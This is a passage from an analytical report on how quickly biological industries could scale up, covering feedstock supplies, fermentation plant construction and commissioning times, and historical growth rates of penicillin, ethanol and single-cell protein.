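Using all the forests would also destroy habitats, expose soil and release much of the carbon the trees hold. About a third of the world's wood is in primary forests, which people have barely disturbed. A government might allow the industry to use only plantations, which would eliminate more than three of the eight possible doublings.

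### Straw and other residues

Farms already produce another large supply of plant material. Smerald, Rahimi and Scheer (2023), in *A global dataset for the production and usage of cereal residues*, note that the stalks and leaves left after a cereal harvest weigh more than the grain. Two of the methods they used estimate the amount of straw from the grain yield. One is

R = Y(c − dY)

where R is the residue per hectare, Y is the grain yield, and c and d are constants for each crop. For wheat, c is 1.96 and d is 0.14. A yield of 3.7 tonnes per hectare then gives about 5.3 tonnes of straw.

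Applying both methods to world average yields of wheat, maize and rice gives about 4.2 billion tonnes of residues a year. This is probably a little high, because fields with very high yields produce less straw per tonne of grain. *The Role of Soil Microbial Consortia* cites a forecast of only 2.0 to 2.1 billion tonnes from all cereals in 2050. That forecast is hard to reconcile with a grain harvest of 3 billion tonnes if residues outweigh the grain.

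Much of the straw already has a use. Residues make up about 19 percent of livestock feed by weight, and people in poorer countries burn some as fuel. Farmers also need to leave part of it on the field to protect the soil, and one estimate for Europe puts that share at 40 to 70 percent. But they burn about 10 percent of all crop residues in the field as waste. A fast-growing industry might reasonably collect a billion tonnes a year without taking much from animals or soil.

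Processing plants can break straw down into sugars, with a practical yield of perhaps half a tonne of sugar per tonne of straw. At that yield, a billion tonnes of straw would supply 500 million tonnes of sugar. Adding this to the current 181 million tonnes would nearly quadruple the total, which is a little under two doublings. Some of the sugar would be xylose, which ordinary baker's yeast can't use, although other yeasts can.

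An industry that starts small can double many more times. If it used a million tonnes of straw a year at first, it could double about ten times before it used up a supply of a billion tonnes a year. Early growth can therefore be very fast without new farmland, if the industry can build enough machines to collect and process the straw. Much of the work would be transport, because straw is bulky and spread across hundreds of millions of hectares. For the same reason, Smerald and colleagues expect users to compete for straw mainly with others in the same area.

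### Feeding a billion tonnes of flies

The fly proposal described in the case for doubling in days needs food on a similar scale. Its last doubling adds about half a billion tonnes of living organisms in two days. Farmed insects typically need around 2 kilograms of dry feed for each kilogram they gain. At that ratio, the last doubling would take a billion tonnes of feed, and the whole 100-day programme would take 2 billion.

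FAO (2026) forecasts a world cereal harvest of 2,999 million tonnes, an average of 16 million tonnes every two days. The flies would eat a billion tonnes in the final two days, about 60 times as much. World trade in cereals is only 508 million tonnes a year, so existing ships and trains could not come close to moving a billion tonnes in two days. Growing the flies close to their food might avoid some of this transport.

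The world should have about 947 million tonnes of grain in stock at the end of the 2026/27 season, according to WAM. That would be enough to grow the flies to nearly half a billion tonnes, one doubling short of the target. If the programme also took the entire cereal harvest from its first day, it would have enough feed by about day 128, a delay of only four weeks. But people and livestock would have to go without cereals for more than four months, and the grain stores would be empty.

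Rice straw is plentiful, but few insects can live on it, because it is mostly tough fibre and contains very little protein. One critic of the proposal, who thought raw biomass would be easy to get, put world production of rice straw at about a billion tonnes a year. That is reasonably close to the 1.2 to 1.3 billion tonnes given by the yield formulas. Two billion tonnes of straw might contain 12 million tonnes of nitrogen, while a billion tonnes of flies would need about 27 million. The designers would have to give the flies another source of nitrogen and microbes that could digest straw, without slowing their growth. Termites can live on wood with the help of gut microbes, but they take longer than two days to double.

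The finished workforce would need food as well. Cattle eat about 2 percent of their body weight in dry feed per day. If the biorobots ate at the same rate, a billion tonnes of them would need 7.3 billion tonnes of feed a year, almost two and a half times the world's cereal harvest. Machines that ran on electricity would not need this feed.

There is probably enough plant matter in the world to grow the first billion tonnes of flies, if they can digest it and the programme can take it from its present users. They are much less likely to keep doubling every two days, because the next doubling would take another 2 billion tonnes of feed and the one after that 4 billion. The world's forests contain 709 billion tonnes of plant matter, including roots. Even if the flies could eat all of it, at that rate they would finish it in 17 more days.

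### Microbes that eat methane

Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas, so they need no farmland. They typically make about half a kilogram of dry cells from each kilogram of methane. The world produces about 2.8 billion tonnes of natural gas a year. If all of it were fed to bacteria instead of being used for heating, power or chemicals, they could make about 1.4 billion tonnes of protein-rich cells a year, nearly half the weight of the annual cereal harvest.

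Current natural gas production could support many doublings of a small industry, since factories that grow bacteria on methane use a tiny share of the gas. After that, growth would depend on new wells, processing plants and pipelines. World gas production last doubled over roughly 30 years. Fast construction might shorten that considerably, but gas is also a limited stock. Proven reserves would last about 50 years at the present rate of production. If production doubled every year, they would last only five doublings, by the formula used for forests.

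Methane also worsens the oxygen problem described in the last section. Cells use so much oxygen to burn methane for energy that each mole of oxygen supports only about 5 to 7 grams of new cells, compared with 46 grams for yeast on sugar. A tank limited to 150 millimoles of oxygen per litre per hour would produce about 0.7 to 1.1 grams of cells per litre per hour. Replacing sugar with methane would save land but could require six to nine times as much tank volume for the same weight of cells. Pure oxygen and higher pressure would help but would require more equipment.

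### Microbes that eat hydrogen

Some bacteria can grow on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, with some oxygen and a source of nitrogen. Electrolysers can make the hydrogen using electricity from any power station. Each kilogram of dry cells takes about 0.44 kilograms of hydrogen and 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Today's electrolysers use 50 to 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so a kilogram of cells needs about 25 kilowatt-hours, with some allowance for pumps, drying and other equipment.

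The cells store about a quarter of that electricity as chemical energy. Solar panels convert about 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, so the whole process stores about 5 percent of the sunlight. This is more than three times the efficiency of the Illinois soybeans during their growing season, and the panels work all year. R&D World's *Comparing energy conversion of plants and solar cells* explains that the two are difficult to compare directly because plants store chemical energy while solar cells produce electricity. Comparing the energy that each process stores in edible cells avoids this problem. The edible cells made with solar power contain plenty of protein, but they can't replace every crop, and they can't replace timber.

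In the average sunlight assumed above, a square metre of panels would support nearly 40 grams of cells a day, or about 140 tonnes per hectare per year. Gaps between the panels might reduce that to 70 tonnes per hectare of land. This is still more than ten times the world average yield of maize, and the panels can stand on land too dry or poor to farm.

Making a billion tonnes of cells a year would take about 25,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly four-fifths of what the world now generates. The electrolysers would have to draw about 2.6 terawatts continuously. Existing electrolysers have a combined capacity of a few gigawatts, which would have to double about ten times. Power stations and factories emit many times the 1.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide required, but the operators would need equipment to capture and purify it.

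Supplying the flies' last doubling this way would be much harder. Producing a billion tonnes of feed in two days would require about 520 terawatts, around 145 times the world's average electricity generation. Producers could instead grow and store the feed over several years, but then the time needed to accumulate it would limit the industry's growth, however quickly the flies could reproduce.

Hydrogen needs no new farmland or growing season, so in the long run its supply could probably expand faster than that of any crop. It would double only as fast as the power plants and electrolysers that produce it. Even if Binder's solar film let power supplies double in about two weeks, the electrolysers would still need steel, nickel or rarer metals, membranes and power converters, none of which the bacteria can supply. A later section covers models of how fast people could build such factories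 in a food emergency.

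## How long plants take to build and commission

A company with a supply of sugar or hydrogen still needs a plant to use it in. The 3.7-year payback time for Humbird's yeast factory starts when the factory opens, and the owners may already have waited several years by then.

### The steps between a decision and full output

During project definition, engineers choose a site, decide the plant's size and list its main equipment. Detailed engineering turns this outline into construction drawings. Meanwhile, the owners apply for permits and order the tanks, compressors and centrifuges. Builders then lay the foundations, put up the frame, set the tanks in place and connect them with pipes and cables. The plant reaches mechanical completion when everything is installed.

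Next, operators commission the plant by running the equipment first with air and water, then at its working temperature and pressure, and finally with the real ingredients. In a fermentation plant they also have to show that they can keep stray microbes out, so they sterilise a tank, fill it with nutrient broth and wait several days to see if anything grows. A drug factory also needs validation, which means the company has to make several consecutive batches, usually three, to the same standard, and regulators review the results.

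*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) measured how long most of these stages took at 44 plants in the United States and Canada. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the study using data from 34 companies. Most of the plants made chemicals or fuels, or processed minerals. Many were pioneer plants, the first to use some new process or machine.

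| Stage | Average length (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 |
| Project definition | 14 | 0–54 |
| Engineering | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |

Without the research, the averages add up to 65 months. Most projects take less time because construction usually begins when the design is less than half finished. If construction began halfway through the engineering, the total would be 55 months, or about four and a half years.

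Some steps can overlap. A workshop can make the tanks while builders lay the foundations, and officials can review permits while engineers finish the drawings. But builders can't order a tank until its size is decided, or install it until the concrete has hardened. The final steps must also happen in order: the last weld, the pressure tests, the sterile trial, and the first real culture. Engineers call the longest chain of such dependent steps the critical path. Extra workers bring the opening forward only if they shorten a step on that path.

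### Plants under construction and recently opened

Liberation Bioindustries, formerly Liberation Labs, is building a plant in Richmond, Indiana, for precision fermentation, in which engineered microbes make a product such as a milk protein. The plant's tanks will hold 600,000 litres. The company's then chief executive told The Plant Base, a trade magazine, that he expected the tanks to produce 500 to 1,200 tonnes of protein a year.

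Liberation Labs agreed to buy the site for its plant in Richmond, Indiana, in January 2023 and expected commercial production by the end of 2024 (Prepared Foods, *Liberation Labs Selects Indiana for First Biomanufacturing Facility*, 2023). It announced $30 million in financing for equipment that April (Liberation Labs, 2023) and began construction on schedule in June (Akella, *Liberation Labs breaks ground on Richmond biomanufacturing plant*, 2023). Two years later, the company, by then called Liberation Bioindustries, gave early 2026 as the new opening date (Liberation Bioindustries, 2025). In January 2026, it described the plant as in the late stages of construction and expected production sometime that year (Liberation Bioindustries, 2026).

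By then construction had been under way for 31 months, although the original schedule allowed only 18 for construction and start-up together. If production begins at the end of 2026, that will be three and a half years after groundbreaking. A lack of money probably caused part of the delay, since the company was still raising funds in 2025. A government in a hurry could avoid the funding delay, but it would still have to install the same equipment.

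Solar Foods, a Finnish company, grows hydrogen-eating bacteria like those in the last section and sells the dried cells as a protein called Solein. It opened its first factory near Helsinki in April 2024, with a design capacity of 160 tonnes a year. According to Inderes' *The ramp up of production at Solar Foods 01 production facility*, by about the start of 2026 the factory had reached the rate it needs to make that much, 1 gram of cells per litre per hour. At that rate, 20,000 litres of culture would produce 160 tonnes in 8,000 hours, or about 11 months.

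A plant can reach the right rate without sustaining it for a year. Solar Foods' sales in the first half of 2026 fell short of expectations, and Westerholm (2026), in *Solar Foods H1'26*, attributed this partly to the factory's limited capacity. A major customer had also gone out of business.

Solar Foods' second factory would eventually make 6,400 tonnes a year, 40 times as much as the first. Preliminary engineering began in February 2025 (Solar Foods, 2025). The company finished the concept design in March 2026 and started on the final design (Westerholm, 2026, *Solar Foods proceeds to the final design phase of Factory 02*). Quartr's *Solar Foods (SFOODS) H1 2025 earnings summary* gives 2028 as the target for first production, about three to four years after preliminary engineering began.

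Solar Foods still hadn't decided to build eighteen months into that period. Its *Half-year report January–June 2026* (2026) put the decision later that year. Finland's public funding agency had offered €77.8 million on condition that the company went ahead and raised the rest of the money. Solar Foods also wanted binding orders from large customers and approval to sell Solein in the European Union. A crash programme could skip most of this waiting, since the delay doesn't depend on how quickly fermenters can be made.

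Established companies can also have long schedules. Novonesis, a Danish company that has made enzymes for decades, is investing €600 million in a plant at Patalganga in India. It expects the site to be fully operational in 2030, according to Food Ingredients First's *Novonesis invests €600M in India enzyme facility to expand biomanufacturing capacity*.

Samsung Biologics, a South Korean company that makes drugs for other firms, builds much faster. It began building its fifth plant in April 2023 and opened it in April 2025, five months earlier than first planned. The plant has 180,000 litres of tanks for growing animal cells, which need cleaner conditions than yeast does. Samsung had already built four large plants nearby, so it could reuse much of the design and rely on experienced builders and staff. It must still validate each drug on the new equipment before selling it.

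### Finished plants that don't yet produce

A plant can be fully built long before it produces steadily. In Florida, INEOS Bio built a plant that heated wood and other waste to make gas, which bacteria turned into ethanol. The builders finished installing the equipment in the first half of 2012, but the company didn't announce commercial-scale production until the summer of 2013, according to Biofuels Digest's *INEOS Bio produces cellulosic ethanol from waste, at commercial scale* (2013). The gas contained hydrogen cyanide, which poisoned the bacteria, and the company had to add equipment to remove it. INEOS put the business up for sale in 2016, before the plant had reached steady output at its design capacity.

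Three other companies built large American plants at about the same time to make ethanol from maize stalks and leaves. DuPont's plant, in Iowa, needed more than 375,000 dry tons of this material a year from over 500 farmers, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *POET-DSM, DuPont, Abengoa begin commissioning cellulosic plants*. It opened in the autumn of 2015, almost three years after groundbreaking. AIChE's *Dupont's New Cellulosic Ethanol Plant Is Open for Business* (2015) reported that DuPont had by then signed its first agreement to license the technology, for a plant in China. Two years later, after merging with Dow, DuPont decided to sell the Iowa plant, which had not yet reached full production.

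Abengoa stopped its plant in Kansas little more than a year after opening it. POET-DSM opened its plant in Iowa in 2014 but did not announce until late 2017 that it had fixed the step that prepares the stalks for fermentation.

A small plant can make its first batch quickly, especially if much of the equipment already exists. At one demonstration biorefinery, builders added two new processing units to an existing core facility. They finished in December 2012, and the plant made its first ethanol from plant fibre in February 2013, according to the project's *Final Technical Report*. But test runs continued until June 2015, so the date of the first ethanol is a poor guide to when such a plant could run routinely.

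The ICCT, a research group that studies transport policy, notes that the most successful producers of ethanol from plant fibre had capacities below 10 million litres a year. They also got their fibre from an existing ethanol process, which gave them a steady supply. Ordinary corn-ethanol plants have been much easier to build. American contractors built the same few designs many times in the 2000s, and construction typically took 12 to 18 months.

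### Why first-of-a-kind plants start slowly

Merrow and colleagues also compared each plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after opening with its design capacity, using monthly figures for 43 of the 44 plants. The plants averaged 72 percent of capacity, up from about 40 percent in the first three months, and 22 of them missed the usual target of at least 85 percent.

The nine plants with no new processing steps averaged 94 percent, and those with at least one averaged 66 percent. In a continuous plant, a failure in one major step can stop all the others, so the least reliable step limits the reliability of the whole plant, and each new step adds another way for it to fail.

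Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts output as a percentage of design capacity:

output = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

N is the number of new steps. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and material calculations that use measurements from earlier plants instead of theory. W rates from 0 to 5 how much trouble the designers had with waste handling. S is 1 if the plant mainly handles solids and 0 if it handles liquids or gases.

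The equation predicts an output of about 40 percent for a plant that processes straw, has three new steps and a waste rating of 2, and bases 30 percent of its calculations on earlier plants. An exact copy would have no new steps and would base all of its calculations on earlier plants, which raises the prediction to 93 percent. Plant size made no measurable difference in the sample.

B matters because engineers use these calculations to size every pump, pipe and heat exchanger, so an error in the predicted output of the first step can make everything after it the wrong size. Design errors rarely delay construction, because a badly designed plant is as easy to build as a good one. They appear during start-up, when correcting them may mean ordering new equipment.

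Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, found that the main problems in processing solids were physical and mechanical, such as wear, corrosion and moving the material, and had less to do with chemistry. A biological industry would face the same problems with straw and maize stalks, which also carry dirt from the fields.

The equation accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in output among the plants, but it would probably do worse on new ones. The researchers chose its four variables from many candidates and measured its accuracy on the same plants they used to fit it. The companies chose which plants to include, and the researchers asked for projects with more new technology than usual. The data are over 45 years old and cover mainly the oil, chemical and mineral industries.

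Other studies from the 1980s broadly agree that new processes take a long time to reach normal operation. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found that basic performance problems in innovative plants typically took four or five years to resolve. In steelmaking, *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981) reported that continuous casting plants could take six years to get from their first good product to regular full output. Most of the plants in the RAND study finished start-up within four months, but a company can declare start-up over well before a plant reaches full capacity.

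None of this directly tests the equation on fermentation plants. In 2010, NREL applied RAND's method to a design for a cellulosic ethanol plant and estimated that the first plant would cost more than twice as much as later ones, but it did not check whether the method was right. The ethanol plants described above fit the general pattern, since they handled solids and used several new steps, but properly testing the equation on them would require their monthly output and design details.

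An industry that copies one proven plant can avoid most of these problems in later plants, but it may copy the plant before anyone has found its faults. If a fault takes a year to appear and the number of plants doubles every two months, there will be 64 times as many plants by then. Fixing them all could shut down much of the industry's capacity at once.

### Administrative delays and physical limits

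With abundant AI and robots, design would probably speed up more than any other stage, because engineers spend most of that stage on calculations, drawings and waiting for one another's decisions. AI might need only a few days to adapt an existing plant's drawings to a new site. Designing a plant for a new process would take longer, because someone might have to run a pilot plant to get measurements that theory can't supply.

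Permits are an administrative requirement, so a government could issue them in advance or waive them, accepting more risk of accidents and pollution. Waiting lists for equipment, by contrast, form when customers order more than suppliers can make. Binder's model leaves out these waiting lists, which is reasonable if suppliers expand in time, but a sudden rush to build thousands of fermentation plants would lengthen them at first.

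Robots would help most during construction. Merrow and colleagues list late deliveries, labour shortages, low productivity, bad weather and strikes as the most common causes of delay, and robots could reduce at least three of these. If a crew working 50 hours a week takes 24 months to build a plant, robots working at the same pace for all 168 hours would finish it in just over seven months. Larger crews could save more time, though the space around each tank would limit the number of robots.

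Adding workers does little to speed up some steps, such as curing concrete. Builders usually test ordinary concrete for full strength after 28 days. It reaches about two-thirds of that strength in a week, and fast-setting mixes can carry loads within a day or two. Curing therefore adds days or weeks to a project, which is too little to explain a delay of years.

Welding is quick too. A 200-cubic-metre steel tank might be 4 metres wide and 16 metres tall. Made from plates 2 metres wide, it would have about 145 metres of seams. One welding machine making four passes along each seam at 30 centimetres a minute would take 32 hours, and several machines could share the work. Cutting and shaping the steel, inspecting the welds and fitting the internal parts would take longer, but weeks should be enough.

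Biological tests are harder to shorten. The standard sterility test for drugs takes 14 days, because a few slow-growing microbes may need that long to become visible. Faster methods can detect many of them within days. Yeast takes about a week to prepare and 16 hours to grow in the production tank, so a plant with several tanks could complete three trial batches in less than two weeks. Animal cells for a drug might need four weeks of seed cultures and two weeks in the production tank, so three batches started two weeks apart in one tank would take ten weeks. American regulators then aim to review a major manufacturing change in four months. AI might reduce that to days if the regulators trusted it.

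Based on the evidence above, the table gives rough estimates for a fermentation plant. The last column assumes a proven design, a cleared site, no permit delays, and suppliers with spare capacity.

| Step | Present practice | With abundant AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–2.5 years | Days to weeks |
| Permits | 3–18 months, partly during design | None |
| Making and delivering equipment | 6–18 months, partly during construction | 2–6 weeks, partly during foundation work |
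| Construction | 12–30 months | 5–9 weeks |
| Commissioning | 2–7 months | 4–8 weeks |
| Validation, for drugs only | 6–12 months | 2–3 months |

The construction estimate is two to three weeks for foundations, one to two for the frame and tanks, and two to four for pipes and cables. Commissioning then takes one to two weeks for pressure tests and cleaning, one to two for water runs and the sterile trial, and two to four for the first cultures and the rise to full output. If the equipment arrives when the foundations are ready, the work takes 9 to 17 weeks. Slow deliveries could add three weeks. A plant that doesn't make drugs could therefore open two to five months after the order, if nothing important goes wrong.

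### What the fastest builders relied on

In September 2020, the German company BioNTech agreed to buy a drug factory in Marburg from Novartis. It began making its Covid-19 vaccine there in February 2021, and European regulators approved the site in March. Six months from purchase agreement to approval is extremely fast for a regulated drug, but BioNTech started with a working factory and about 300 trained employees. Its vaccine also needed less cell culture than most biological drugs, because enzymes make the RNA outside living cells.

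The Stanford Emerging Technology Review argues that an established biomanufacturing process can respond quickly to sudden demand, and the conversion of the Marburg factory supports this. But converting a factory mostly changes what it makes and adds few fermenters or clean rooms. The industry also eventually runs out of suitable factories to convert.

Prefabrication saves time because workers can build modules and test their pipes and wiring in a factory while others lay the foundations on site. GE Healthcare sold a complete drug factory called KUBio in prefabricated modules and said it could be running in about a year and a half, roughly half the usual time. The lag still starts when steel is committed to the modules, so it is longer than on-site assembly, even if that takes only two weeks. Keeping finished modules in stock lets each new plant open sooner, but their steel produces nothing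 while in storage.

Single-use equipment also saves time, because the plant needs less cleaning equipment and steam piping. Operators grow the cells in a sterile plastic bag inside a steel holder and throw the bag away afterwards. Most of these bags hold 2,000 litres or less. Matching Samsung's fifth plant would take 90 bags of 2,000 litres, and matching the production tanks in Humbird's yeast factory would take 600. Yeast would also need more oxygen and cooling than most bags can provide. During the pandemic, demand for bags and filters rose so sharply that some buyers waited a year. A crash programme would therefore have to expand the bag factories first.

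Some large factories outside biotechnology have been built quickly on new sites. Tesla broke ground on its car factory in Shanghai in January 2019 and delivered the first cars made there at the end of that December. The company already had a car design, experienced Chinese suppliers and strong support from the city government. Binder's best-practice figure for a large industrial site is even shorter, at six months, but a fermentation plant would also need time for sterile trials and cultures.

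### A realistic range of lags

Today, a copy of an established plant takes roughly one and a half to two and a half years from groundbreaking to regular production. Corn-ethanol plants are at the fast end, while a large drug factory may need longer to validate its first product. Design, permits and finance often add six months to two years. A first-of-a-kind plant more often takes three to five years from the decision to build to first output, and it may need several more to reach its design capacity, if it ever does.

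A well-funded crash programme using current technology could plausibly build plants of proven design in 6 to 12 months and convert some existing sites in 3 to 6 months. Both estimates assume that suppliers have the equipment or can make it quickly, which becomes less likely as the programme grows.

The estimate of two to five months with abundant AI and robots is much less certain, because nobody has built a large fermentation plant from bare ground that quickly. Even two months would be too slow for weekly doubling. With five weeks of construction and four of commissioning, the average input would wait about six and a half weeks (half the construction time plus all of the commissioning). Weekly doubling requires this lag to be no more than about five weeks, even if plants pay for themselves within hours.

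## How fast biological industries have expanded

American penicillin may be the fastest-growing biological industry on record. Its output probably doubled about once a month for part of 1943, though production for the whole year was only about 13 kilograms. Nobody has recorded a biological industry that doubled every week. Brazil's fuel ethanol industry, which was much larger, took a year and a half to double during its fastest expansion.

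The doubling times below are averages calculated from output at two dates. Output can grow faster than capacity, because a company that switches to a better strain or starts using idle tanks makes more without building anything. These doubling times therefore tend to make construction look faster than it was.

### Penicillin during and after the war

Penicillin comes from a mould. In 1941 the Oxford scientists Howard Florey and Norman Heatley took it to the United States to get help producing it. American companies made 21 billion units in 1943, 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. A unit is 0.6 micrograms of the pure drug, so output rose from about 13 kilograms to 1 tonne and then to 4.2 tonnes.

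The first of those increases was 78-fold, a doubling every 58 days. The next was 4.3-fold, a doubling every 173 days, or every 180 days using the slightly different totals for 1944 and 1945 in Bangladesh Post. Bangladesh Post also puts production in 1949 at 133,229 billion units, or about 80 tonnes, so output doubled only every 11 months between 1945 and 1949.

Growth was even faster for part of 1943. HistoryNet reports that companies made as much penicillin in July as in the previous six months combined. If growth was steady and exponential, output doubled roughly every 31 days.

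Much of the early gain in penicillin production came from biology. The strain that companies eventually used came from a mouldy cantaloupe from a market and made six times as much penicillin as Alexander Fleming's original, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, also found that the mould produced far more when they fed it corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch factories.

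Penicillin output doubled 8.4 times between 1943 and 1945. Changing strains gave a sixfold gain, or 2.6 doublings, so even if every producer changed strains in those years, nearly six doublings had other causes. One was the move from flasks to tanks. According to Time's wartime report *Penicillin Production*, this cut the mould's shortest growth cycle from six days to three, so each vessel could produce twice as many batches. The rest came from better food for the mould, better methods of recovering the drug, and new factories.

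Penicillin makers could build on existing industrial fermentation. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes how American firms were already growing moulds in large vats to make acids for food and drink. Pfizer had used a mould to make citric acid since 1919. In 1943 it bought a disused ice factory in Brooklyn, and about six months later it was making penicillin there in large tanks.

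The government also removed the commercial risk. The army was ordering 150 million units a week by the spring of 1943 and took 85 percent of production in 1944. BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* reported in September 1943 that new penicillin plants received top priority for construction and equipment. More than twenty companies joined the effort and shared their methods freely, according to *Alexander Fleming*. In Britain, where the research had begun, air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials held production back. By 1944 the United States was making 95 percent of the world's supply, Time reported.

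Growth probably slowed after 1944 because producers had already made the easiest improvements and were no longer starting from almost nothing. Lack of demand doesn't explain the slowdown. Supplies met military needs that year, according to the National Library of Medicine, but civilians were still short of the drug, and doctors kept finding new uses for it.

The industry was still small in 1945. By a rough estimate, 40 tanks of 10,000 gallons (38 cubic metres) could have made the country's entire output. This assumes that each millilitre of broth contained 100 units, companies recovered half of them, and each tank completed 90 batches a year. The tanks' combined volume would have been about a third larger than that of the six production tanks in Humbird's yeast factory.

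### Fuel ethanol in Brazil and the United States

Brazil launched its national ethanol programme, Proálcool, in November 1975, after oil prices had quadrupled and the world price of sugar had collapsed. Ethanol production grew from about 0.56 billion litres in the 1975–76 season to 3.4 billion four seasons later, a doubling time of 18 months.

Mill owners achieved this mainly by attaching distilleries to existing sugar mills and diverting cane they could no longer sell profitably as sugar. The government offered cheap loans, and the state oil company bought the ethanol at a guaranteed price. After 1979, investors also built independent distilleries with their own plantations, and carmakers began selling cars that ran on ethanol alone. Output grew more slowly in this phase, doubling every 3.3 years to reach 11.8 billion litres in 1985–86.

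Brazil's ethanol production then stopped growing. Oil prices fell by about half in 1986, the government cut its support, and sugar became more profitable again. Brazil made slightly less ethanol in 1990–91 than it had five years earlier. By then drivers had suffered shortages and were giving up on ethanol cars.

Over the decade of growth, ethanol output increased 21-fold while the cane harvest only about tripled. The harvest therefore doubled roughly every six or seven years, even with subsidies and plenty of land. Ethanol output could grow so much faster only because it initially used a small share of the cane.

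The American expansion of ethanol came later and depended on maize. Output rose from 8.1 billion litres in 2002 to about 50 billion in 2010, doubling about every three years. It grew fastest between 2006 and 2008, when its doubling time was a little over two years. Several states had banned a competing fuel additive, oil prices were rising, and maize was cheap until about 2006. Congress gave fuel blenders a tax credit and, from 2005, required them to use increasing amounts of renewable fuel. Builders could also copy a few standard plant designs, as described in the last section.

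Maize prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, and several ethanol companies went bankrupt. By 2010 most American petrol already contained close to 10 percent ethanol, the most that ordinary cars were then approved to use, and the legal requirement for maize ethanol was approaching its ceiling. Output grew slowly after that, reaching about 61 billion litres in 2024. At that rate, the next doubling would take nearly 50 years.

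The maize supply would soon have limited ethanol's growth anyway. Ethanol plants used about a tenth of the American maize crop in 2002 and about 40 percent in 2010, although roughly a third of the grain's weight came back as animal feed. Doubling ethanol production again would have taken about 80 percent of the crop.

### Protein from oil and gas

In the 1960s and 1970s, oil and chemical companies expected to make large quantities of single-cell protein, meaning microbes grown as food or animal feed. BP grew yeast on paraffins, which are waxy compounds in crude oil. With an Italian partner, it built a factory in Sardinia that could make 100,000 tonnes a year. Italian authorities worried about residues in the product and never allowed normal production, and the partners abandoned the project in 1978.

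The British company ICI produced Pruteen, an animal feed consisting of bacteria grown on methanol. Its factory opened around 1980 with a single fermenter of 1,500 cubic metres and a capacity of at least 50,000 tonnes a year. The technology worked, but higher oil and gas prices had made methanol more expensive, while soybean meal, a competing feed, stayed cheap. ICI stopped production within a few years and never built a second factory, so Pruteen production has no meaningful doubling time.

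The Soviet Union continued production for longer because planners decided what to build without relying on market prices. It opened its first large paraffin-yeast factory in 1973 and had eight by 1989. If they were similar in size, capacity doubled about every five years. Public protests over pollution and allergies then led the government to close or convert the factories.

Production of protein from methane has grown even more slowly. *Microbes* dates industrial production to the 1970s, when researchers tested the protein as feed for pigs, chickens and cattle. Half a century later, the same review describes one of the leading producers as making only several tonnes, even though the bacteria grow quickly.

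### Growth from a small start and from a large base

The table compares each industry with the organism it used. The organisms' doubling times are for good conditions. The Soviet row gives the number of factories because reliable output figures are scarce.

| Industry and period | Size at start and end | Industry's doubling time | Organism's doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US penicillin, 1943–44 | 13 kg to 1 tonne | 58 days | About 6 hours | 230 |
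| US penicillin, 1944–45 | 1 to 4.2 tonnes | 173 days | About 6 hours | 690 |
| US penicillin, 1945–49 | 4.2 to 80 tonnes | 11 months | About 6 hours | 1,400 |
| Brazilian ethanol, 1975–79 | 0.56 to 3.4 billion litres | 1.5 years | 1.7 hours | 7,900 |
| Brazilian ethanol, 1979–85 | 3.4 to 11.8 billion litres | 3.3 years | 1.7 hours | 17,000 |
| US ethanol, 2002–10 | 8.1 to 50 billion litres | 3.0 years | 1.7 hours | 16,000 |
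| US ethanol, 2010–24 | 50 to 61 billion litres | 49 years | 1.7 hours | 250,000 |
| Soviet paraffin yeast, 1973–89 | 1 to 8 factories | 5.3 years | About 3 hours | 16,000 |

The penicillin industry expanded the fastest, although it relied on the slowest-growing organism. This is partly because penicillin is so potent that a few tonnes were enough for a country at war. American ethanol output in 2010 weighed about nine million times as much as American penicillin output in 1945. Penicillin makers could double production many times without noticeably affecting the supply of steel, sugar or electricity, whereas ethanol makers used enough maize to affect its price.

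Sugarcane is a better comparison for ethanol than yeast, because most of the sugar in an ethanol plant becomes alcohol and how fast the yeast grows hardly matters. Cane planting material can double in 3.6 months, by the estimate given earlier, so Brazilian ethanol at its fastest took about five times as long to double as the cane could have.

A small industry can still grow quickly. Solar Foods' planned second factory would make 40 times as much bacterial protein as its first. If it reached full capacity four years after the first did, the company's output would have doubled about every nine months on average. But the two factories' combined output would still be smaller than that of one ordinary yeast factory.

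### Expansions modelled for a food emergency

The historical industries had to compete for money and customers. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit, have modelled what might happen if governments made food production the top priority. Most of their scenarios involve a nuclear winter in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail, but industry still works.

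*Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) models a factory that makes 100,800 tonnes a year. The factory would normally take 87 weeks to build. Round-the-clock construction would reduce that to 27 weeks but raise the cost from $329 million to $481 million. The researchers allowed four weeks for planning before construction and assumed that each new factory would run at half capacity for about five months.

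The programme would spend at most $489 billion a year, which is what companies in related industries, such as chemicals, power and paper, normally invest. That would pay for about 1,000 factories a year. The first wave, of roughly 530, would open after 31 weeks. At the end of the first year, these factories would still be running at half capacity, making protein at 7 to 11 percent of the rate the world needs. The programme would take 2.5 to 4.5 years to meet all of the world's protein needs.

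Because the budget is fixed, capacity grows linearly. The second wave doubles it after 27 weeks, but the next doubling takes two more waves, or about a year, and the one after that takes two years. To sustain exponential growth, the programme would also have to expand the industries that make fermenters and compressors, which the model doesn't include.

Two members of García Martínez and Pearce's team had earlier used growth rates to estimate that methane-fed bacteria could supply all the world's calories in about six months. When the team included construction time, the estimate rose to 10 years. The team regards the newer estimate as conservative. It calculates that with unlimited money and no shortages, builders could put up enough factories at once to supply all the calories in about 13 months.

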